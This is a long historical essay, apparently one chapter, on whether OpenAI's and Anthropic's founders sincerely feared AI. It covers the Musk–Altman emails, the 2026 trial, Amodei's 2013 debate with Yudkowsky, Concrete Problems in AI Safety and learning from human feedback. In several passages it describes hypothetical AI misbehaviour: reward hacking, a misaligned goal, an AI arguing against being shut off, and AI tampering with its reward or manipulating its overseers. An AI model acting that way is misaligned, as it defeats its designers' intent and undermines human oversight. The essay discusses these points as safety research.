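On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been "thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He thought a laboratory at Y Combinator could attract many of the fifty or so best researchers. He proposed that some sort of nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff get "startup-like compensation if it works". The laboratory would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is a court exhibit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

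Altman's first line, about whether AI could be stopped, fits the fear in his posts, because people rarely ask that about a technology unless they see some reason to stop it. The line was also likely to appeal to Musk, who had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" the previous autumn. Like Legg in 2008, Altman then concluded that because somebody would build the technology, the right people should build it first. He wrote two sentences about the possibility of stopping AI and did not mention slowing it down.

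Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and a board of five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists the five as Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

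This was a strange board for someone who had just argued publicly that governments should oversee AI. Altman had chosen himself and four billionaires, but no government officials or safety researchers. But he also thought that whoever ran the team should probably stay off the board, so the person in charge of building AGI would not have decided how to use it.

By 20 November Altman had in mind a smaller board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* describes another exhibit, which contains a proposal to Musk for a safety board that would act as a "second key" for anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance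 was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

Altman gained no publicity from these safeguards because the public did not know about them, but they may have helped him with Musk, who cared about them and was providing funding.

### The letter to the government

The two men had already begun another project, an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI. According to Musk's lawyers, Altman suggested it in March 2015. Rumours of the letter spread, and in April Hassabis asked Musk about it. Musk argued that regulation might "accelerate AI in the long term", because research could be banned if an AI caused great harm without any oversight.

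In his June email Altman wanted to hold the letter back until the laboratory was under way, then release it with a note explaining that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off the list of signatories and expected more people to support the letter once the laboratory was public. Waiting made tactical sense, since officials might listen more closely to someone who was building the technology. But in the posts he had wanted safety research to start immediately, and by June he was willing to delay his appeal for rules until he could also use it to advertise his laboratory.

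It isn't clear that the letter ever came out. Musk's lawyers say it appeared on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including those of Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That sounds like the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which came out in January, before Altman approached Musk about a letter. An October release also doesn't fit Altman's plan, because he did not announce the laboratory until December.

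### "Great companies"

In early June, between the two emails, Altman made what may be his most quoted remark about AI. On stage at a conference held by Airbnb, a start-up Y Combinator had funded, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. He also suggested $100 billion for safety research in the same appearance, which people who quote the remark usually leave out.

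The engineers in the hall probably took the remark as a joke, though critics treat it as a confession. In longer versions of the quotation, Altman says that AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world. People joke about things they really fear, but "most likely" is gloomier than his posts, in which he gave no probability, and it would be a mistake to treat a line from a stage interview as his considered estimate. The second half of the remark is easier to believe, because as an investor in start-ups he had good reason to expect great companies. He evidently saw no contradiction between thinking that AI might be fatal and wanting people to build businesses with it, and he had proposed his own laboratory to Musk only a week or two before.

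### The charge that Altman echoed Musk

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival company in 2023 and sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in February 2024. That *Complaint* (2024) said Altman had "purported to share" Musk's concerns about AGI. In August Musk filed a second, much harsher *Complaint* (2024) in federal court. It alleged that Altman had "feigned altruism" to get free start-up capital, and that his talk of safety and openness was "hot-air philanthropy" used as bait in a long con.

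The best-known version of the charge comes from Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*. In *Book excerpt*, Hao (2025) writes that, by Musk's later account in a lawsuit, Altman seemed to have "mirrored" all of Musk's statements about AI to gain his trust. The verb seems to be Hao's. Musk's lawyers used it in February, but to say that Musk's own concerns "mirrored" earlier ones of Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy.

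Musk's own chronology weakens the charge. His lawyers quote Altman's post of 25 February 2015 and then say that Altman approached Musk in March to draft the letter. In the first complaint they place the approach after the second post, and in the later one they place it in "early March" and call it "testing the waters". So Altman had published his fear of AI before the first conversation on the subject that Musk describes. But Altman already knew Musk, who had once shown him around the SpaceX factory, and he could have written the posts with Musk in mind.

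The wording gives Musk a little more support. In October 2014 Musk had called AI probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, and four months later Altman wrote nearly the same thing, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But both statements also resemble the thesis of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended on Twitter in August 2014 and Altman praised in his post. The two men could easily have arrived at similar wording independently after reading it.

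Musk's more distinctive worry was about Google. He thought AGI would be especially dangerous in the hands of a closed, profit-seeking company, and he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Altman's posts barely touch on this. The machine they describe is dangerous because it may be indifferent to people, no matter who built it. In the email of 25 May, Altman brings up Google in the third sentence, and from then on he writes much more about who will control AI than about whether anyone can. The charge of mirroring therefore fits the emails much better than the posts. That doesn't show he was pretending, since he and Musk had been working on a letter together for two months and Musk may simply have persuaded him.

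Musk's lawyers had a reason to interpret all this in the worst way, because a fraud claim requires a lie and not just a broken promise. OpenAI's lawyers replied in October 2024 that Musk had taken the "carcass" of his old contract claim and "larded" it with fraud and racketeering (Fortune, 2024). The company later called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. Altman testified in May 2026 that he and his colleagues started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). That doesn't answer the charge that he copied Musk, since Musk claims to have had the same motive.

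### The launch and Scott Alexander's objection

OpenAI opened its launch announcement on 11 December 2015 by saying it wanted to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that everyone would read the opening and the press would quote it. Neither of the drafts they exchanged mentions danger. The published announcement mentions it further down, in a sentence that gives equal space to how much human-level AI could benefit society. If Altman and Musk thought talk of extinction was a good way to attract staff and attention, the opening was the best place for it, and they left it out.

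The founders thought the mission would attract staff. In an email that November, Brockman told Musk that he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and that this was probably the best way to become a leading research institution. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao makes the broader accusation that Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to win over researchers and the public because he could not outspend Google or get there first. She points to a saying he posted on his blog in 2013, that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries and the most successful create religions. The emails support her claim that the mission was useful, but they don't show that Altman adopted it for that reason. Her argument also concerns benefit and openness rather than fear of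 extinction.

In an interview with Altman and Musk on the day OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether its work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be "open source and useable by everyone", and that everything else the group developed would be available too. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He described the bad outcome as a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went "off the rails" or fell into the wrong hands.

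Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was read by many people worried about AI, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Levy and the founders were discussing who would use a superhuman AI as if it were a microwave. He called that a lesser problem than whether anyone could control it. If anyone could control the first superhuman AI, he wrote, humanity would have done better than it had any right to expect.

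Alexander described a race between a careful developer, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers understand the danger and join Dr. Good's team, giving it a long enough lead to be careful. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears. Dr. Amoral downloads the work and switches it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first run.

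If AI progresses slowly and is easy to control, openness prevents a monopoly and does little harm. Alexander worried about a "hard takeoff", in which, to use his example, an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He thought this possible partly because it took some twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons, so a small gain in intelligence may make an enormous difference. In a hard takeoff, there would be no period in which many roughly equal AIs could restrain one another. He also argued that if openness is a mistake, it might kill everyone, whereas a company with a monopoly on controllable AI would be a much smaller disaster, and one that governments know how to fight.

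Ten months earlier, Altman had written that progress might suddenly "go vertical" and that a good outcome was not the default, which are both of the assumptions that make openness dangerous. He may have changed his mind by December, but his emails suggest that he never meant to release everything and that he gave Levy a simpler, more attractive version of the plan. In June he had told Musk they would keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and in November he planned the rule about dangerous technology. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed three days before the interview, promises to open-source technology only "when applicable".

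On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email from someone who had read Alexander's post and thought OpenAI might be increasing the risk. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied to him and Altman within an hour. Sutskever accepted the logic and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after someone had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." The published exchange contains no reply from Altman.

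This is the clearest case in the early emails of private statements differing from public ones. It shows that OpenAI's leaders exaggerated their openness, partly to attract researchers. It also shows that they took the danger seriously in private, since Sutskever's reason for sharing less later was that an unscrupulous group might build an unsafe AI. In March Brockman told Wired's fact checker, more accurately, that OpenAI might choose not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

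### The 2016 profile

In October 2016 The New Yorker published *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, a profile by Tad Friend. Altman told Friend that he was preparing to survive a disaster, and that he feared the release of a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people, and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks, and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He listed the virus first, which was the disaster he had thought most certain in 2015.

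The profile is better evidence that Altman worried about disasters in general than that he worried about AI in particular. His stockpiling suggests the worry was sincere, since someone who was pretending would probably not have bothered, although it cost a rich man little. The preparations make more sense for a pandemic or a war, because neither gas masks nor land in Big Sur would protect him from the kind of AI he had described in his posts.

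Friend also sat in on a conversation at OpenAI in which Amodei, who had recently joined, complained that people in the field, including Bostrom, believed OpenAI's goal was to build a friendly AI and then release its source code. Altman said they did not plan to release all of it, "but let's please not try to correct that", because corrections usually made things worse. The misunderstanding was close to what Altman himself had told Levy. When Amodei asked what the goal was, Brockman said it was to do the best thing there was to do, which he admitted was a little vague.

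Altman told Friend that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would ask why this group got to decide what happened to him. His earlier proposal to Musk had been for governance by five people. He gave no date or method for the elections, and a much smaller group was soon quarrelling in private over control of OpenAI.

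### The quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed more money than donors were likely to give. Sutskever thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware, but that OpenAI would have to increase its spending exponentially every year. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sent Musk a plan in three stages: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project at a date he marked with two question marks.

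The founders fell out over who would run the company. Shivon Zilis, an adviser, wrote to Musk in August that Brockman and Sutskever considered one demand non-negotiable, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Altman later testified about a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, and Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

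On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years affect their decisions, and had kept quiet about control because their own equity looked good enough.

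They wrote to Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they couldn't tell what he was trying to achieve. They didn't see why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and asked how it connected to his political goals.

The email may be the best evidence about Altman's motives in the early record. The colleagues who wrote it had worked with him for nearly two years and were writing privately, yet they still couldn't tell what he wanted. They were asking about his ambition, however, not whether he was really afraid of AI. In the same email they praised him for standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to let the issue drop. He could have done that because he feared a dictatorship or because he wanted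 to be in charge himself.

Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would no longer pay for what might become their start-up. The next morning Altman wrote, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### The Charter

Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018. In April Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published that month. In the draft, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It also said it expected to need substantial resources. Less than a year later, it created a company that could take investors' money.

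OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

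OpenAI's promise to join forces with a careful rival that was close to AGI answered part of Alexander's objection, because the two developers would no longer have to rush. Very few organisations promise to give up if a rival is winning, and one that saw no danger in AGI would have had little reason to. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to success. In 2018 DeepMind was the most likely to get there first, and OpenAI's leaders were unlikely to call it value-aligned, since they had written seven months earlier that they feared Hassabis might create a dictatorship. The promise was therefore easy to make, and it probably appealed to the recruits OpenAI wanted. It was still more than Altman had offered in 2015, because it gave outsiders a written standard to hold OpenAI to.

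### What came out in court

Musk's case depended on whether OpenAI's leaders had deceived him about staying a nonprofit, and Brockman's diary was his best evidence. In November 2017, two months after Altman's cheerful email, Brockman wrote in a private note that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they were "doing b-corp" (turning into a kind of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the note when she sent the case to a jury in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In another entry, quoted by Local News Matters, Brockman predicted that Musk would be right to complain that "we weren't honest with him" about wanting a for-profit company without him.

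Brockman was writing only for himself, so there is little reason to doubt his unease about what they were telling Musk. The diary counts against the claim that the founders were always open with their main donor. It is much weaker evidence about Altman in 2015, because Brockman was describing his own thoughts two years later, and someone can mislead a donor about a company's legal form while being sincere about the danger of AI. Musk had also been willing to consider a for-profit company in July 2017, and his co-founders maintained that he had known of the plans all along.

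Testifying on 12 May, Altman denied trying to steal a charity and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the dispute as being about whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Bloomberg reported that Altman called Musk a critical contributor to the early OpenAI and attributed the lawsuit to jealousy.

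On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was unanimous but advisory. Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal.

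## Amodei's safety research and discussions from 2013 to 2019

Altman wrote posts and letters about the danger of AI, but Dario Amodei mostly wrote research papers. A paper can be stronger evidence of concern than a post, because it takes months that could have been spent on something else, and other researchers can check whether it helps with the problem. But research can also build a scientist's reputation or give an employer something to sell, so someone who doesn't fear AI may still have good reasons to do it.

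In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that safety research used many of the same skills as the rest of machine learning, so people who went into it would have secure and well-paid careers. He also liked the lack of competition. He said he could join 200 people working on the same topic or try to set a new direction.

### The 2013 argument with MIRI

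On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, also attended. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that the strategy was bad. MIRI published a summary of the disagreements and a 62-page transcript, which is also on Open Philanthropy's website. MIRI edited and paraphrased the conversation, so the transcript may not give the speakers' exact words.

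Amodei and Yudkowsky first argued about whether safety has to be designed into an AI from the lowest level up, which Amodei doubted. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, sold a system that could see as well as a human, based on something like a neural network. He wanted to know whether using it as a part would make a whole AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it if the learning algorithm was well understood and the part made no decisions. He worried about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI's own code, where one mistake could permanently change its purpose. Amodei agreed that those parts were a concern.

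Yudkowsky then gave an example of an AI with the wrong goal. Its programmers see that it makes people happy, but its real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them without making anyone happier.

Amodei found this hard to believe. He argued that to make real people smile, the AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy, so it was strange that the programmers would give it an "incredibly brittle" goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers didn't know what its goal was, only that it had behaved well the last 10,000 times. He feared that the programmers would misunderstand the AI, not that it would misunderstand the world. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt still considered this kind of failure implausible.

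Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first fail because they misunderstood it, in which case safe systems and working systems would overlap to some extent. Yudkowsky thought an AI had to work in order to be safe but could work without being safe.

Amodei accepted part of the argument for catastrophe, agreeing that a paperclip maximizer could exist and even that most possible AIs would be one in some mathematical sense. He was more hopeful about the AIs that people would actually build. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that predicted nanomachines would consume the Earth in 19 years if anyone shut the AI off. Amodei said people should shut it off anyway, unless they had very high confidence in its values and honesty.

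Most of Amodei's remedies relied on people watching the AI as it worked. It could explain its plans and ask whether the steps made sense, and designers could limit the rounds of feedback to give it less opportunity to manipulate people. He thought the danger came from an AI including people's reactions in its plans. Yudkowsky objected that a harmful step could hide in an explanation too complicated to follow. Amodei concluded that their underlying disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing inside.

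Amodei also advised MIRI to interest academics by describing its problems in plain English, with enough detail and a reason to care. He thought researchers would be smart enough to do the rest, but Yudkowsky expected that he would have to solve at least half of a problem himself before anyone took it up.

The transcript is good evidence that Amodei took the argument for catastrophe seriously before he had anything to gain from it, since he spent hours discussing it. It doesn't show that he expected a catastrophe, because he had come to tell the people who did that they were wrong about several things.

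### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, described five problems in fairly plain language and proposed experiments on each. Amodei wrote it with Chris Olah and Dan Mané, his colleagues at Google Brain, and with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI, which Amodei joined about a month later.

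"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. A criminal who uses AI to commit fraud does not cause an accident in this sense, because the harm is intended. The paper sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, or what Altman had called a fitness function. The objective may be right but take too many resources to check often. The system may also do harm despite having the right objective, because it has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind. The paper illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

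**Side effects.** A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A penalty for broken vases would not help much, since an office contains many other things to damage. The designer could penalize every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing it. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop.

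In **reward hacking**, a system may find an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them. If a designer rewards the robot for using bleach because offices get cleaner when it uses more, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target.

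**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. It could ask people about every object, but that would make it impractical to use. It has to ask rarely and learn from the answers when it can safely guess.

**Safe exploration.** A robot learns by trying things. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can rule out the dangers they foresee, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This is much harder for a system that runs a power grid, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

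**Distributional shift.** A robot that learned to clean factories may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned about systems that are wrong but confident, because they don't request help.

The smiling-faces example from 2013 is a fairly clear case of reward hacking. Smiles were a good measure of happiness until the AI became powerful enough to produce them without happiness. Amodei had called this kind of failure implausible, but less than three years later he co-wrote a paper that described it as possibly "a deep and general problem". He may have changed his mind, or he may have needed examples that looked more like real systems. He soon had such an example from a racing game that OpenAI used for training. A boat in the game earned points by hitting targets along the course, and he told Wiblin that it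 could score most by circling in a small lagoon full of targets without finishing the race.

### What the paper shows about fear of extinction

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used examples such as a robot breaking a vase and deliberately avoided the subject of human extinction. It acknowledged that much of the public discussion was about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that raising them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It also said that AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity".

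"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can't show by itself that Amodei feared extinction, because someone who thought the idea ridiculous could have written nearly all of it. But a few passages described problems that an office robot is unlikely to cause. The paper warned that an AI whose reward depends on a human might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also suggested setting traps to catch an AI that tampers with its reward, but added that a capable enough one might see through them. People at MIRI had worried about similar problems for years.

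Publishing the paper did Google no harm and probably helped it. In an August 2016 interview, Amodei described the paper's reception to Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Google had put the paper on its research blog, and most of the press coverage had headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term fears, said that these were the right people asking the right questions. The paper would have been a poor choice if Amodei had wanted to make AI sound powerful by frightening people.

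Other researchers could test the paper's ideas in a way that nobody could test Altman's posts. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the paper's five problems with real cases to find aspects of the harm that such frameworks leave out.

### The interviews of 2016 and 2017

Amodei was more direct about long-term risk when he talked to people who already worried about it. He told Baum that humanity might face Bostrom's extreme scenarios eventually and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He thought such a scenario would arise if a problem like reward hacking occurred in a system more powerful than humans. He called his difference with the people who worried about long-term risk "more tactical", because he wanted to work on problems that he could test on existing systems.

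In the same interview, Amodei traced his interest in safety to ordinary failures. He had seen speech recognisers do very well with American accents and terribly with others, and a Google photo program had labelled Black people as gorillas. He left out that he had argued with Yudkowsky about paperclip maximizers before joining Baidu to work on speech. He mentioned having read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he made his concern sound more ordinary than it was by presenting himself mainly as an engineer bothered by unreliable software.

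He explained the reason a year later to Wiblin, who worked for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that was coaching people for jobs in AI safety. Many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or feared that discussing it would encourage that idea. He thought this was silly, and wanted to show them research that made systems more reliable now and "ultimately points towards AGI". He looked for present-day problems that resembled future ones and could be tested. This makes the 2016 paper somewhat better evidence of long-term concern than it looks, though he gave the explanation afterwards and to a sympathetic audience.

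When Wiblin asked about the dangers of superhuman AI, Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity if it was powerful enough and people handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the default outcome, but he thought people should take it seriously as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad event. He also worried that a disturbed person or a hostile state might deliberately use a safe AGI to do harm.

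Amodei thought there might be a better than even chance that ways to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He still thought the precautions made sense, and compared them to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He gave no probability of extinction, but "tail risk" suggests one near the bottom of Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent, or below it.

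Amodei wasn't trying to slow AI down, and he said his work might even speed it up a little. He explained that OpenAI generally believed people have to be at the forefront of AI to make it safe. Legg had reasoned in much the same way in 2008, and the argument was as convenient for OpenAI in 2017 as it had been for DeepMind.

Amodei had some stake in what he told Wiblin, because a reputation for taking safety seriously was worth money to his employer. OpenAI had about 55 staff, of whom three or four did technical safety work, and he invited listeners to apply. He named OpenAI's three main donors as Musk, Altman and Moskovitz. Moskovitz gave through Good Ventures, a foundation that relied on Open Philanthropy's advice, and Amodei was himself a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. But he also said that the gloomiest analyses might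 well have misunderstood the problem, which was an odd thing to say if he was trying to please worried donors and recruits.

He also said, "I've no interest in getting rich from AGI", because AGI would change what money meant. This was easy to say at a nonprofit, and Anthropic has since made him a billionaire. The remark is weak evidence of his motives either way, since people often become rich from work they would have done for less money.

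### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Amodei and Legg published a paper together, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), with three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. Amodei told Wiblin that the collaboration was partly meant to get the two laboratories used to working together, so that they would be less likely to race. Emails from that September show that OpenAI's leaders still feared Hassabis.

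The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. This works well in chess, where a simple rule determines who has won. It is much harder to write a formula for scrambling an egg properly, and an agent that follows a bad formula may do something nobody wanted. The authors connected this difficulty with recent concerns about AI whose goals differ from ours, and cited Bostrom's book. They replaced the formula with human judgment, in four steps:

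1. The agent acts, more or less at random to begin with, and the system makes video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, or says that they are equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give each clip a score that explains the person's choices.
4. The agent learns to earn high scores from the predictor, and new clips of its behaviour go back to the person.

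The steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the person. The researchers assumed that if the predictor gives clip A a total of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, the chance that the person prefers A is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives 95 per cent. The difference between two chess players' ratings gives a chance of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the predictor's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because people sometimes click on the wrong clip, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

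They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as ones that could see the score. The games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal in most of them. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

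The authors then tried tasks that had no score. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They also found that the feedback had to continue throughout training. Collecting it all at the start sometimes led to a small accident of the kind the 2016 paper described: an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

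The method works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. Amodei told Wiblin that it was only a little progress on one problem and that "you don't want AI systems tricking you". In 2018 he, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving proposed in "AI safety via debate" that two AIs argue against each other while a human judges, so that each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. That paper is better evidence of long-term concern than the backflip experiment, because it addresses AI too capable for people to check directly, and no such system was close in 2018.

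### From backflips to chatbots

Companies later used the preference method to turn language models into products. A language model learns to continue text, so it may follow a user's question with more questions instead of an answer. To train it to answer, developers show people several replies to the same request and ask which is best. A reward predictor learns from their choices, and the model then learns to write replies that score highly. This is the 2017 method applied to text instead of video clips, and it is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

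Training with human feedback took about five years to get from Atari games to a product. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger, Legg and others, proposed a research programme based on learning rewards from people. In 2020 Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. Work on following instructions came next, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both the summarisation and instruction work along with the original paper. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in this way in 2022, and Anthropic used human feedback to train its chatbot, Claude.

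Amodei knew early on that the method would be useful for more than safety. In the 2016 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that learning from occasional feedback would probably help reinforcement learning regardless of safety. When he explained the new method to Wiblin, he gave holding a conversation and being a good personal assistant as examples of goals too complicated for a formula. A sceptic could argue that this was product research presented as safety research.

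In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and its language models could not yet hold a useful conversation. Paying contractors to compare clips of simulated robots was an unlikely choice for someone trying to make money from AI as quickly as possible. Amodei more likely worked on the method for the reasons he gave, and it later turned out to be valuable. The work is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice, since it helped his career, his employer and later his own company. By making chatbots useful, it also probably intensified the race he had hoped to prevent.

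### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

Amodei also led the OpenAI team that created GPT-2, according to the interviewer's introduction in *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose from a short opening. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

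Many researchers were annoyed, including Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, who accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. There were grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists in advance, and the newspaper reports that it was too dangerous to release were good publicity. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced the capped-profit company that would take investors' money.

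However, OpenAI's leaders had planned to become more secretive long before they had GPT-2. Sutskever had proposed it in January 2016, and they wrote in the Charter of April 2018 that they expected safety and security concerns to reduce what they published. They also gave outside researchers access to GPT-2 to study possible misuse, which they didn't need to do to get publicity. Delaying the release didn't offer much protection, though. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had built their own version of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing.

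OpenAI listed only narrower dangers and did not claim that GPT-2 could threaten humanity. It described the staged release partly as an experiment that might help laboratories work out how to handle more dangerous models later. That would explain its caution with a fairly harmless one. But the release could set an example for other laboratories only if they heard about it, so OpenAI would have wanted publicity even if its caution was sincere.

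## Whether the founders kept these positions after commercial success

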